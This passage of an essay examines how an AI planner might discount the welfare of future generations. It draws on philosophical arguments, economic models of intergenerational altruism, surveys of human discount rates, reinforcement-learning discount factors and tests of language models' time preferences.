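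Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021) defends the stronger claim that closeness in time always strengthens our duty to save people, whether or not they are related to us. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years, and she can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000. He argues that closeness in time could give rise to special obligations, like those we have to friends and compatriots.

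Opponents often say that such intuitions come from failing to imagine the future vividly. Lloyd doubts this, because 5,000 strangers today are about as hard to picture as 6,000 strangers in seventy years, especially if life has changed little by then.

But a simpler explanation is that people may not fully believe the second missile will go off, since seventy years is a long time for someone to find another way to stop it or for it to rust. A 17% chance of that makes the expected deaths equal, and people with such doubts could prefer to save the 5,000 just because those deaths are more certain. Even if the intuition does reflect a lower value for later lives, it supports only a low discount rate. A rate of 0.26% a year makes 5,000 lives now equal to 6,000 in seventy years. At 1%, the woman should let 10,000 people die later to save the 5,000 now, and at 5% she should let 150,000 die. Lloyd,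 like Mogensen, thinks the weight on later lives must level off somewhere above zero.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the same online debate as Yudkowsky, noted that few people will spend anything now to prevent the destruction of the planet in the distant future, and concluded that they do not care about it. Someone replied that people ignore the distant future because they can neither foresee nor influence it, so thinking about it would be a waste of effort. We can't determine from behaviour alone which explanation is right. Even if Hanson's is, it doesn't follow that people are right to care so little.

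Hanson also published a reply to Yudkowsky's essay. As one reader understood it, he assumed that we know very little about what later people will need, and thought it better to give them resources and let them choose how to use them. At a 5% return, £100 grows to about £13,000 in a century. If spending the £100 now would produce something worth only £5,000 to people in a hundred years, we should invest it for them instead.

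This is good advice whenever the investment is safe and the money reaches the right people, but a planner who doesn't discount welfare would follow it too. The advice doesn't help when money can't undo the damage, as when a waste store leaks and kills people, who can't benefit from a fund whether it holds £13,000 or £13 billion.

Another commenter defended the 5% rate itself, arguing that people's borrowing and saving show they would rather have a dollar today than $1.05 next year, and that it can't be absurd to use a rate they apply to their own lives. Chichilnisky and her co-authors see no reason why an individual's impatience should matter to ethics. A man who spends his pension at forty makes himself poor at eighty, but if he discounts the welfare of people in 2200, the harm falls on them.

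### What invariance proves

Perplexed, who made the 2010 proposal, thought that Yudkowsky had asserted a discount rate of zero without arguing for it. One possible argument is that moral value does not change over time. Perplexed replied that this could mean two different things. Let v(s, u) be the value that someone judging in year s gives to a life in year u. The two principles are then:

- Weak invariance: v(0, 1) = v(100, 101)
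- Strong invariance: v(0, 1) = v(0, 101)

The rolling evaluation date rests on weak invariance, the principle that a life one year ahead has the same value in every century. Strong invariance is the principle that someone judging today should value a life next year and a life in 101 years equally. Perplexed accepted the weak principle and rejected the strong one.

Weak invariance means that the value of a life depends only on how far ahead it is, so we can write its weight as f(d), where d is the number of years ahead and f(0) is 1. Many functions meet this condition, including 1/(1+d). With that function, someone today prefers saving eleven people in year 11 to saving ten in year 10, because 11/12 is slightly more than 10/11. But in year 10 they prefer saving the ten, who now count in full, because each of the eleven counts for only half.

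Time consistency rules out such reversals. For lives in two particular years to trade off at the same rate whenever we compare them, each extra year of distance must multiply the weight by the same factor. That factor is f(1), so f(d) = f(1)^d, which is the exponential formula if we write f(1) as 1/(1+δ). At a rate of 1%, for example, a life one year away has a weight of 0.990 and a life 101 years away has a weight of 0.366, whether we count from today or from a century from now. Any constant rate passes both tests, even a negative one, which gives later lives more weight.

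So Perplexed was right that weak invariance and time consistency don't show that the discount rate should be zero, but they don't show that it should be positive either. Perplexed admitted to not having argued for a positive rate.

The missing premise is impartiality, and the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi devised a way of arguing for it. They asked what someone would choose without knowing which person they were going to be. Imagine that you will be one of seven people, of whom three are in danger today and four will be in danger in fifty years. Saving the three gives you a 3/7 chance of survival and saving the four gives you 4/7, so you should save the four. The date makes no difference, and the discount rate is therefore zero. (Chichilnisky and her co-authors note that the method breaks down for an infinite population, in which nobody can have an equal chance of being each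 person.)

A defender of discounting may refuse to choose without knowing who they are, because they then wouldn't know who their children are either. This objection is reasonable if the discounting rests on family ties, but much less convincing if a life is supposed to count for less only because it is later.

Family ties, however, do not lead to exponential discounting. Each generation can favour its children as much as the last one did, which satisfies weak invariance. But the weight given to later generations levels off once kinship has faded, so the discount rate is not constant. Justifying a constant positive rate would require a reason for concern that weakens by the same proportion every year, forever, and neither Mogensen nor Lloyd claims to have found one.

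### Can an AI inherit a parent's permission?

If people may favour their own children and grandchildren, an AI acting for everyone now alive may arguably favour the next generation too. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda sent a rescue robot instead of swimming out themselves. They would still be entitled to save their own children, so it would be odd for the robot to draw lots between those children and Zoya. On this view, an AI that refused to favour the next generation would be holding people to a stricter morality than their own.

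The best reply is that an AI acting for humanity is more like a coastguard than a robot owned by two mothers. A coastguard officer may love her daughter more than anyone, but she abuses her position if she sends the only boat to her daughter for that reason. The people who set up a coastguard want it to treat them all alike, partly because it has far more power than any parent on the beach. An AI that manages the world's resources for centuries would have far more power than a coastguard.

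The AI's long life also matters. Mogensen defends declining discount rates partly by arguing that the people of 2100 and the people of 2200 are different people, so we can't accuse them of inconsistency if their plans conflict. An AI that lasts from 2100 to 2200 is one agent, and may not have that excuse. If it lets the waste store leak, it will also still be there in 2200, serving the people who are injured. An AI that carries out the conflicting plans of successive generations could be defended by comparing it to a civil service, which can do the same for successive governments without being irrational. That defense doesn't cover an AI that itself discounts.

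Even an AI that serves the living should not assume that they want to favour those close to them as much as they are allowed to. Mogensen thinks that parents must favour their children to some degree, and may favour them much more than that. A parent may buy an expensive present even when a cheap one would do and the difference could help a child in extreme poverty, but may also buy the cheap one and give the difference away. An AI that always bought the expensive present would be making that choice for the parent. So it would have to ask people how much they want to favour those close to them, and some would say they do not want to discount later lives at all.

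The coastguard comparison seems stronger when the AI's decision would injure people, as with the waste store, because even parents may not harm strangers to benefit their children. The robot comparison is more persuasive when the AI distributes benefits that nobody yet has a claim to. If people in 2100 want to spend a windfall on their grandchildren's schools instead of on a fund for 2400, the AI can carry out their wishes.

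## How would each generation rationally regard the ones after it?

The LessWrong proposal assumes that people in 2100 would be rational to leave 2200 mostly to their successors. Perplexed imagined them reasoning that 2200 will get its due attention in 2180, in 2190 and especially in 2199. "Let the future care for itself," they conclude. "It certainly isn't going to care for us!" This reasoning combines two arguments, that later people will deal with later problems in time and that the people of 2200 can do nothing in return for those of 2100.

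Another contributor to LessWrong, with a background in economics, sketched a moral version of the first argument, in which people owe most to those around them, less to the next generation, and roughly 30% less with each generation after that. The next generation will see more clearly than we can what the one after it needs, so its help is less likely to backfire. Distant generations also have plenty of predecessors to look after them, while the next one "has only us", so anyone who spreads their concern too widely gives the next generation too little.

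A discount of 30% per generation is about 1.2% a year if a generation lasts thirty years. Each generation gets 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so someone ten generations ahead counts for 1/35 as much as a person today. A reader replied that there could easily be more than 35 times as many people by then, and together they would outweigh everyone now alive. The population would have to grow by 1.2% a year for three centuries, from eight billion to about 280 billion, to reach that size. The same reader asked why a neighbour should matter more than four of her great-grandchildren. At this rate she matters less than they do, because each of them counts for 0.34 as much as she does and the four together count for 1.37 times as much.

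Neither reply deals with the point about predecessors, which has some force. The tenth generation from now receives concern from all ten generations before it, totaling 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 and so on, or about 2.3, while the next generation receives only 0.7, from us. But these amounts add up only when any of the ten generations could prevent the harm. If a harm to the tenth generation can be prevented only today, only our concern for it counts, which is about 1/35.

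### Where exponential weights come from

The people Perplexed describes care somewhat about 2110 and a little about 2200, but that alone doesn't explain why their concern should fall by the same proportion every year. One explanation from economics starts with parents who want their children to be satisfied with life as a whole, including how the grandchildren are doing.

Let w be a generation's own welfare and S its total satisfaction, which includes what it gets from caring about others. If each generation values its own welfare plus a fraction a of the next generation's total satisfaction, then

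S₀ = w₀ + a × S₁

The children feel the same way about their own children, so S₁ = w₁ + a × S₂. Putting the second equation into the first, and carrying on down the generations, gives

S₀ = w₀ + a × w₁ + a² × w₂ + a³ × w₃ + …

These weights decline exponentially. If a is 0.5 and a generation lasts thirty years, the discount rate is about 2.3% a year. But nobody in this family cares directly about a grandchild. A grandmother minds her granddaughter's suffering only because it upsets her son.

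Suppose instead that people also care directly about their grandchildren's satisfaction, with a weight b:

S₀ = w₀ + a × S₁ + b × S₂

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, children still get a weight of 0.5. Grandchildren get 0.25 through their parents and 0.2 directly, for a total of 0.45. Great-grandchildren get 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.325. The weight falls by half at the first step, by a tenth at the second and by more than a quarter at the third, so no single discount rate describes the decline.

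*Discounting and Future Selves* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, working paper 2002, revised version published 2005) derives the general rule for converting one kind of weight into the other. The table applies it to four families.

| Direct concern for later generations' satisfaction | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Children 0.5, grandchildren 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
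| Children 0.6, grandchildren 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| All descendants, halving each time (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 …) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the first row is exponential. In the third, grandchildren count for more than children. The last row is the most surprising, because direct concern halves with each generation, as shared genes do, yet every later generation has the same total weight of one half. For example, concern for a great-grandchild arrives by four routes (directly, through the child, through the grandchild, and through both), each worth an eighth, which add up to a half. So even people who care about their descendants strictly in proportion to kinship, and who also respect what those descendants care about, need not discount one later generation relative to another.

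Sáez-Martí and Weibull also found that some ways of discounting imply ill will toward later generations. Suppose people give their children's own welfare a weight of 0.8 and their grandchildren's a weight of zero. Their children care about those grandchildren, so anyone who wants the children to be satisfied must care a little about the grandchildren too. The total weight on the grandchildren's welfare can be zero only if people put a negative weight, −0.64, on the grandchildren's satisfaction. This never happens if the discount rate is constant or falls with distance in time. The finding counts against an AI that plans for a fixed number of years and gives no weight to welfare after that, at least if the AI is supposed to act for people who respect their children's wishes.

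Galperti and Strulovici (2017) point out in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* that a generation could also have exponential weights (1, a, a² and so on) if it cared directly about all later generations but ignored the fact that they will care about their own successors. A grandmother is more likely to have this attitude than to be totally indifferent to her granddaughter, but it requires her to overlook her son's love for his daughter when she considers how well his life is going.

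The derivation also assumes that everybody is equally altruistic, and Millner (2016) showed that it is not robust when people differ. Suppose a woman gives her children's satisfaction a weight of 0.5, while half of her descendants' families use 0.3 and the other half use 0.7. Her weights on the next four generations are then 0.5, 0.25, 0.145 and 0.0925. They fall by 50%, then 42%, then 36%, because the more caring families account for a growing share of the remaining weight.

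### A game between generations

Once people care directly about their grandchildren, the generations disagree. In the family with weights of 0.5 for a child and 0.45 for a grandchild, the son might have a chance to give up 10 units of his own welfare for his daughter's sake. His mother would want him to do it if the girl gained more than about 11 units, but he would do it only if the girl gained more than 20, because he counts his own welfare in full and his daughter's at half. His mother is no more generous than he is, since she would make a sacrifice for him only if he gained more than twice what she lost.

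Galperti and Strulovici proved that this disagreement doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If all generations have the same preferences and respect their successors' satisfaction, their plans always agree only when each generation cares about just itself and the next. When people care directly about every later generation, each generation is more reluctant to make a sacrifice than to have a later one make it. On this account, the disagreement comes from caring about more people and needn't be a sign of weak will or confusion.

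Their theory also casts doubt on fixed weights of any kind. The better their descendants' lives go, the less satisfaction people may get from each further improvement. In that case, a disaster that will strike one later generation makes people today more willing to sacrifice for the future. How much a person in 2200 counts would then depend on what happens to everyone else, rather than on the date alone.

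Economists usually model the conflict with weights that drop once after the present generation and then decline exponentially. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced this form to model saving between generations. They called it imperfect altruism and called ordinary exponential weights perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici reverse the labels, because a generation with exponential weights cares directly only about its children, while one with the other weights cares directly about everyone who comes later.

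A simple saving game shows what the conflict costs. Each generation inherits a fortune, spends part of it and leaves the rest, which earns a fixed return. Doubling a generation's spending always adds the same amount to its welfare. Everyone gives later generations the weights 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which fall by 20% a time after the first drop and add up to 2. If a generation leaves a share s of its fortune, its own spending is proportional to 1 − s and that of every later generation is proportional to s. It therefore chooses s to maximise

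ln(1 − s) + 2 × ln(s)

The present generation's best choice is to spend one-third and leave two-thirds, but it would like its successors to leave more. From the next generation onward, the weight it gives each generation is only 20% less than the weight it gives the one before, and by those weights the next generation should leave four-fifths. The next generation will also leave two-thirds, because by then it is the one making the sacrifice.

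If all generations could agree on one share to leave, they would choose 77%. The first generation would gain as much from this pact as from a 12% larger inheritance, and the fifth generation after it would inherit twice as much as it would without the pact. Every generation would prefer the pact to having none, but each would do better still if it spent a third of its inheritance while its successors kept to the agreement.

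An AI that served each generation in turn, as Perplexed suggested, would carry out this worse plan faithfully. If every generation used the same exponential rate, they would not conflict, since each would want all the others to leave the same share.

An AI could also avoid taking sides by adding up the satisfaction of all generations. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, asks whether parents' love for their children should then affect the sum. Suppose each generation gives its children's welfare a weight of 0.5, and the planner itself doesn't discount. If the sum starts with the people now alive, they count for 1 and their children for 1.5, which is 1 in their own right plus 0.5 because their parents care about them. Altruism seems to favour the future here only because the sum leaves out the parents of the people now alive. If the planner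 counts those parents' concern too, the people now alive also come to 1.5.

Eden finds that the two effects cancel exactly when the population grows at a constant rate, and nearly cancel at the growth rates human populations have had. The planner is left with the discount rate it started with. This result requires the planner to keep counting people's preferences after they die, which an AI that works mainly for the living would not do. But if Eden is right, an AI that counts everyone, past and future, can't derive a discount rate from parents' love for their children.

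### Will later attention be enough?

Perplexed's people are right that harms in 2200 will get more attention as the date approaches. At a discount rate of 2%, people in 2100 would give a harm in 2200 14% of its full weight, and people in 2190 would give it 82%. The later attention helps only if people can still prevent or reduce the harm by then.

Suppose the leaking waste store will do 5 units of harm in 2200. Sealing it in 2100 would mean giving up 1 unit of welfare, but by 2190 the drums will have corroded and sealing it would mean giving up 6. In 2100 the AI discounts the harm to 0.69 units, which is less than 1, so it leaves the store alone. In 2190 it discounts the harm to 4.10 units, which is less than 6, so it leaves the store alone again. The people of 2200 then suffer 5 units of harm that the AI could have prevented in 2100 by giving up 1. By 2190 even an AI that didn't discount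 would be right to do nothing, because sealing the store would then reduce welfare more than the leak would.

The AI might act at some date in between. The discounted harm grows by 2% a year as 2200 gets closer, so the timing depends on how fast the cost of sealing grows. In the table, the assumed cost is 1 unit in 2100 and rises steadily after that.

| Yearly rise in the cost of sealing | When the AI seals the store | Cost by then |
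|---|---|---|
| None | 2119 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2138 | 1.5 |
| 1.5% | 2176 | 3.1 |
| 2% or more | never | – |

A steady rise in the cost from 1 to 6 over ninety years is just over 2% a year, so in the original example the discounted harm is always about 0.69 of the cost or slightly less, and there is no good time in between to seal the store. An AI that didn't discount, or had a discount rate below 1.6%, would seal the store in 2100 in every row, at a cost of 1.

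Dealing with a problem later therefore works if its cost grows more slowly than the discount rate. Even then, waiting can be wasteful. In the third row, the people of 2176 pay three times what the job would have cost in 2100, and they have no say in the delay.

Still, even without discounting, it is often sensible to wait for more information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the store will leak, and engineers will know whether it will by 2150. Sealing it in 2100 costs 1 and prevents an expected harm of 1.5, for a gain of 0.5. If the AI waits until 2150, sealing costs 2, but the AI can seal the store only if it is faulty. Waiting therefore gives a 30% chance of spending 2 to prevent a harm of 5, for an expected gain of 0.9, so an AI that counts everyone equally should wait.

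If sealing in 2150 costs 4 instead, the expected gain from waiting is only 0.3, so the AI should seal the store at once. The two choices are equally good when the later cost is about 3.3. So waiting makes sense when the problem will still be fixable at a reasonable cost and later people will have learned enough to make up for any rise in that cost. If the engineers will learn nothing by 2150, waiting has no advantage even at a cost of 2.

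The contributor who proposed the 30% discount relied on the second condition, that later people will know more. This holds for many problems. For example, nobody in 1900 could have done much good by planning the details of hospitals for 2000. But the first condition fails for extinct species, exhausted aquifers and poisons that spread, where better knowledge may arrive too late to use.

Somebody also has to act eventually. The people of 2100 can leave the store to those of 2130, who can use the same reasoning to leave it to those of 2160. A long-lived AI is in a better position than a succession of governments because it can set a date for the decision and still be there to make it. It would then have to compare the cost of acting now with the cost of acting on that date, rather than just assume that someone will attend to the store.

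### What can later people do in return?

Perplexed also argued that the future "certainly isn't going to care for us". But if people owed help only to those who could repay them, they wouldn't discount exponentially. People in 2100 can expect something back for several decades from those they will live alongside, but nothing directly from people born after they die. They would therefore give almost everyone alive in 2200 a weight of zero, while exponential discounting at 2% a year would give those people a weight of 0.14. The parents in the derivation above didn't need repayment either, because they already cared about their children.

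Repayment can also come from a third party. With pensions, for example, each generation supports the old and later receives support from the young. *The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation* examines several such arrangements, including self-enforcing family rules, state pensions combined with child benefit, written constitutions and voting.

Suppose a family rule requires every working adult to give 10 units to a retired parent, but only if that parent obeyed the rule while working. An adult with two children gives 10 and receives 20 thirty years later. Saving the 10 at a return of 2% would have produced 18, so obeying is better. An adult with one child gets back only 10 and does better to break the rule and save. The rule also works only if people know who has obeyed it and no generation is known to be the last. If one were, it would have nobody to support it and so no reason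 to give, which would remove the previous generation's reason as well, and so on back to the present.

Affection can lead one generation to support another when self-interest does not. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017), in *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, study overlapping generations who care about their parents as well as their children. They find that governments acting for such people can have an incentive to set up and maintain a pay-as-you-go pension system. People pay for their parents' pensions partly because they care about them, but this works only between generations that are alive at the same time.

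Pensions pass resources to the old, but the people of 2200 need an earlier generation to seal the store. A chain of generations could achieve this if each made its support for the old depend on what they had done for later generations. The people of 2130 might refuse full pensions to a generation that had left the store unsealed. But they won't live to see the leak, so they have little reason to be strict unless they expect the people of 2160 to penalise them for being lenient. Every later generation until 2200 would need to expect the same from its successors, so a single forgiving generation could break the chain. How well real people keep up such chains is a question for experiments.

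The pact in the saving game has the same weakness. It could hold if each generation left 77% as long as all its predecessors had, and went back to leaving two-thirds after any breach. A generation that broke the pact would then lose benefits worth 12% of its inheritance, so it would do better to comply. But after a breach, the next generation would rather restart the pact than go back to two-thirds. If every generation foresees this, the threat of ending the pact won't deter any of them from breaking it.

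One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about discounting suggested deals across time, in which people today invest for the future and later people agree to remember and revere them. Such deals don't require time travel, because someone's wish to be remembered can be fulfilled after death. The commenter also observed that people now do little to remember or revere their own ancestors, which is a reason to doubt that later people would keep their side. Later people would also keep the investment even if they broke the promise.

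For such a deal to hold, people today must care about what happens after they die, or at least enjoy expecting it, and they must trust their successors. In Eden's model, a planner who can commit in advance makes that trust possible. For example, if a father enjoys believing that his children will live well after his death, the planner will promise that they will, and will later keep the promise as though it could still affect him. Eden also considers a society in which people's satisfaction stops mattering once they die. Even there, a norm of respecting earlier generations' wishes may benefit everyone, or it may raise welfare in only some periods.

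An AI that works from 2100 to 2200 could be that planner. It could record what the people of 2100 were promised in return for sealing the store, and it would still exist when the promise came due. But it could keep the promise only if its designers let it give weight to promises made to the dead. In 2200, Perplexed's AI would mostly satisfy the people then alive, so it would drop the promise whenever they preferred. People in 2100 who understood this would have no reason to accept the deal. They would be right that the future wouldn't care for them, partly because of how the AI was designed.

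## How much do people and AI systems discount later welfare?

An AI that learned its discount rate from people, as Perplexed proposed, would need to measure how much they discount. Economists have usually done this by asking them. In 1990 and 1991, pollsters telephoned households in Maryland, around Washington and across the United States and asked them to choose between two government programmes against pollution that cost the same. Typically, one would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. Other households were offered delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years. A follow-up question changed the number of later lives or the delay to find the point at which people switched programmes. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) used the answers to estimate the median respondent's discount rate at each delay.

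| Delay | Respondents | Median discount rate | Later lives equal to one life today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 475 | 16.8% | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 480 | 11.2% | 3 |
| 25 years | 462 | 7.4% | 6 |
| 50 years | 528 | 4.8% | 11 |
| 100 years | 442 | 3.8% | 45 |

These rates assume continuous compounding, so they are slightly lower than the yearly δ (a rate of 16.8% corresponds to a δ of 18.3%). On these figures, the median American would save three lives today rather than four in fifty years, and would choose the later lives only if there were at least about 33 of them.

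The answers do not fit exponential discounting, which applies the same rate at every delay. An AI that used the rate from the five-year question would let about 20 million people die a century from now to save one person today, compared with 45 people if it used the rate from the hundred-year question. Some of this gap may arise because the rows of the table come from different polls, but the rate also falls within individual polls, from 16.8% to 11.2% in the national one and from 7.4% to 3.8% in Maryland. The answers about short delays are also weak evidence of how people value later generations, since nearly everyone a programme saves in five years is already alive. Only the last row is mainly about people not yet born.

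People also disagreed widely. In the hundred-year version, 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. With a delay of 25 years, 38% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 4,000 later. But about one respondent in ten had a negative discount rate and chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Some of them said they felt responsible for future generations. An AI with a single discount rate would have to find some way to average these people's rates.

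### Why people chose the present

The Washington and national polls asked people who had always chosen the present programme to explain why. In Washington, 32% said that people should live day by day, 31% that technological progress would provide other ways of saving the later people, and 15% that the future was uncertain. In the national poll, the figures were 21%, 23% and 11%.

Respondents who cited technology or uncertainty gave reasons for instrumental discounting. They also rejected the terms of the question, which said that the later programme would save a definite number of people who would otherwise die. Cropper and colleagues concede that respondents who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question. These two kinds of answer made up nearly half of the explanations in Washington and a third in the national poll, so the median rate of 3.8% over a century probably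 overstates how much less people think later lives are worth. "Live day by day" sounds more like pure discounting, although someone might also say it because they think planning is useless.

At delays of 25 years or more, having children under 18 at home raised people's discount rate by about 1.45 percentage points. Over 25 years, that means asking for 44% more later lives in exchange for one today. This seems to be the opposite of what we might expect if people discount because later generations are more distant relatives, since parents would then care more than others about the next few decades. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children, and in 25 years the children will be adults who can look after themselves. That explanation involves concern for family, but has little to do with kinship fading over the generations.

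The discount rate also rose by about 0.7 percentage points with each additional ten years of age at the longer delays, so a 70-year-old would ask for about twice as many lives in 25 years as a 30-year-old would. If this pattern held, an AI that took its rate from the people alive at the time would discount more steeply as the population aged.

### The answer depends on the question

A survey can prompt people to discount when they would not otherwise have thought of it. In 2003 the decision researcher Shane Frederick published a survey of 401 people that compared seven ways of asking about saving lives now or in the future. With many of these formats, he found no preference for the present generation over later ones. One format asked people to choose between two programmes. Another, called matching, asked them how many lives saved later would be as good as a given number saved now. In *How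 to measure time preferences* (2013), Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues report that matching produced lower discount rates than choice.

He argued that when a pollster offers a choice between saving 100 lives now and 200 lives later, people may conclude that later lives ought to count for less, because otherwise there would be no reason to ask. Matching doesn't give people a figure from which to draw that conclusion.

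Even the order of the questions can change the result. Hardisty and colleagues describe studies in which people chose repeatedly between a smaller sum of money soon and a fixed larger sum later. People were more patient when the smaller sum started high and fell than when it started low and rose, although they saw the same pairs of sums. One theory is that people work out how patient they are during the first question or two and then try to be consistent.

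In experiments about money, Hardisty and colleagues found that matching gave people fewer hints about how to answer, but choices better predicted whether they smoked or paid off their credit cards. We therefore can't quickly conclude that only matching finds people's real discount rate. An AI that wants to predict what people will do should probably offer them choices. But this predictive advantage is not much help if the AI wants people's considered view of what later people are owed.

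*Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports a more recent survey of about 500 people in Britain, recruited online and not representative of the country. One question asked how many future lives they would have to be able to improve to choose that over improving 1,000 present lives. Of those who gave a number, about 26% of people aged 35 or over and about 7% of younger people answered 1,000 or less, which treats a future life as worth at least as much as a present one. But older people were also slightly more likely to agree that we should prioritize helping people now. Age made no significant difference to whether people agreed that future people count equally.

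These answers don't necessarily conflict. Someone can think that a person in 2200 matters as much as a person today and still give priority to the present, because people in need today are easier to help. In a survey only about priorities, this respondent would appear to discount later welfare.

### Is it doubt or lack of concern?

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 5,095 Americans to examine how uncertainty and distance in time interact. In the first, 246 people each made 44 choices between saving one person now for certain and taking a stated chance of saving ten people in a future generation. The chance ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the future people lived 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. Someone who counted everyone equally and cared only about the expected number of lives saved would choose the ten whenever the chance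 was above 10%, whatever the date.

People were more willing to save the ten when success was more certain, but they demanded more certainty the further in the future the ten were. The statistical model for the hundred-year choices implies that a typical participant switched to saving the ten when the chance of success reached about 82%. At that point, one life now was worth 8.2 expected lives in a century, a discount rate of about 2.1% a year. For the three longer delays, the models put the switching point above 100%, so a typical participant would have saved the one person even if the ten were certain to live. Those estimates look unstable, and I would rely only on their direction.

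Exponential discounting makes the answers about the longest delay especially hard to explain. Anyone who chose the ten people in 100,000 years, even when success was certain, gave each of them a weight of at least a tenth. To leave that much weight after 100,000 years, a constant discount rate can be at most 0.0023% a year. At that rate a life in a century counts for 0.998 of a life today, so someone who discounted so little would have no reason to demand 82% certainty in the hundred-year question.

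Since the stated chances were the same at every delay, a general dislike of risk can't explain why people demanded more certainty at greater distances. But they may not have believed the stated chances, since a promise to save ten people 100,000 years from now with 90% certainty is hard to take seriously. Later experiments in the series suggest that doubt influences concern rather than the reverse. People who thought that help for the far future was more likely to work felt more obliged to give it and were more willing to support policies for it. If Law and colleagues are right, part of the public's discounting is instrumental and would shrink if people trusted the forecasts more. An AI that followed CEV, by asking what people would want if they knew more, might therefore arrive at a lower discount rate than a poll would show.

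People also seem to feel less distress at the suffering of others when it lies in the future, as Coleman and DeSteno found in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*. This resembles the weak imagination that Ramsey blamed for pure discounting. The finding doesn't show whether these people also believe, on reflection, that future suffering matters less.

### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Many AI systems are built with a number called a discount factor, which is easy to mistake for an attitude to the future. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions one step at a time and receives a numerical reward after each. Training adjusts the system towards actions that lead to a higher total, and the total usually gives later rewards less weight:

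r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting with γ equal to 1/(1+δ), so a γ of 0.99 is a discount rate of about 1% per step.

But the length of a step varies between systems. A step might be a move in a game or a tenth of a second for a robot. With a γ of 0.99, the weight halves every 69 steps, which is about seven seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and 69 years for a system that sets a budget once a year. If an engineer makes the robot act twenty times a second and leaves γ alone, the weight halves twice as fast, even though nobody has decided that the future matters less.

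One practical reason engineers use the discount factor γ is that the undiscounted total reward can be infinite when a task has no end, and the system then can't compare courses of action. With a γ of 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100.

The rewards also need not have anything to do with welfare. A chess program trained with a γ of 0.99 learns to win sooner rather than later, but it gives no weight to anyone's welfare, now or in 2200. Engineers could even use a low γ to train a system that plans for all generations equally. Suppose the system drafts a plan for storing nuclear waste, and assessors reward it on the same day for how well the plan protects people over the next thousand years. The reward arrives within a few steps, so the discount factor barely reduces it, and the assessors decide how much weight to give each of the thousand years.

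### An AI that runs a government

If a designer uses welfare as the reward, the discount factor becomes a judgement about how much later welfare counts. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use welfare this way for an AI that might set taxes and public spending. At each step, the AI's reward is a measure of social welfare calculated from individuals' levels of satisfaction, such as the average or the level of the worst-off person. They define the AI as aligned with society only if it always maximises the expected total of this reward, discounted by γ at each step.

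The stated reason for discounting is that humans prefer immediate reward. This makes some sense within the model, which keeps the population and everyone's preferences constant. Nobody is born or dies, so the AI only trades earlier years against later years in the lives of the same people, who may well be impatient. If a real government used the formula for a century, γ would also reduce the weight given to the welfare of people who were not yet born when it started and so had never expressed any impatience.

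The discount factor γ also affects how accurate the AI's predictions must be. The AI plans with a model that predicts how society will respond to its actions, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that it can find a nearly optimal policy if the predicted probabilities are close enough to the true ones. If we accept a shortfall from the optimum that is a fixed fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible totals of discounted welfare, the permitted error in the probabilities is proportional to (1−γ)⁴. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the permitted error 625 times smaller, and with no discounting (γ = 1) it is zero.

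The proof therefore offers no guarantee for an AI that gives all generations equal weight. It does not show that such an AI would be unsafe, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary, and another proof might provide the guarantee. But a designer who wanted a guarantee would have a reason to choose a higher discount rate, and that reason would be unrelated to anyone's preferences or to what later people are owed.

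### Language models and money

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing and could pick up human impatience from it. Most tests for this impatience use choices about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. The study used the answers to estimate the later sum that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and then drew a curve showing how the weight on money fell with time.

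A hyperbolic curve fitted the discounting of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, well, while an exponential curve fitted it badly. Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome at delay t a weight of 1/(1+kt), which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Among the models that gave consistent answers, larger ones were closer to the hyperbolic curve. *Utility Engineering* notes that people also tend to discount hyperbolically, and concludes that these models place considerable weight on the future.

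That conclusion goes further than the test, which stopped at five years. Suppose k is 0.1 a year, so that money in five years has a weight of 0.67. An exponential discounter with the same weight at five years has a rate of about 8.4% a year. After a century, the hyperbolic weight is 0.09, about 300 times the exponential weight of 0.0003. The shape of the curve therefore matters a great deal over a century, but a curve that fits five years of choices about money may not describe what a model would choose for 2126.

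In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models' discount rates (k) were between a third and an eighth of the human rate of about 0.013 a day. At the human rate, $100 in a month is worth $72 today, compared with between $88 and $95 at the models' rates. Earlier tests had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people, and that both were more patient in German and Mandarin than in some other languages.

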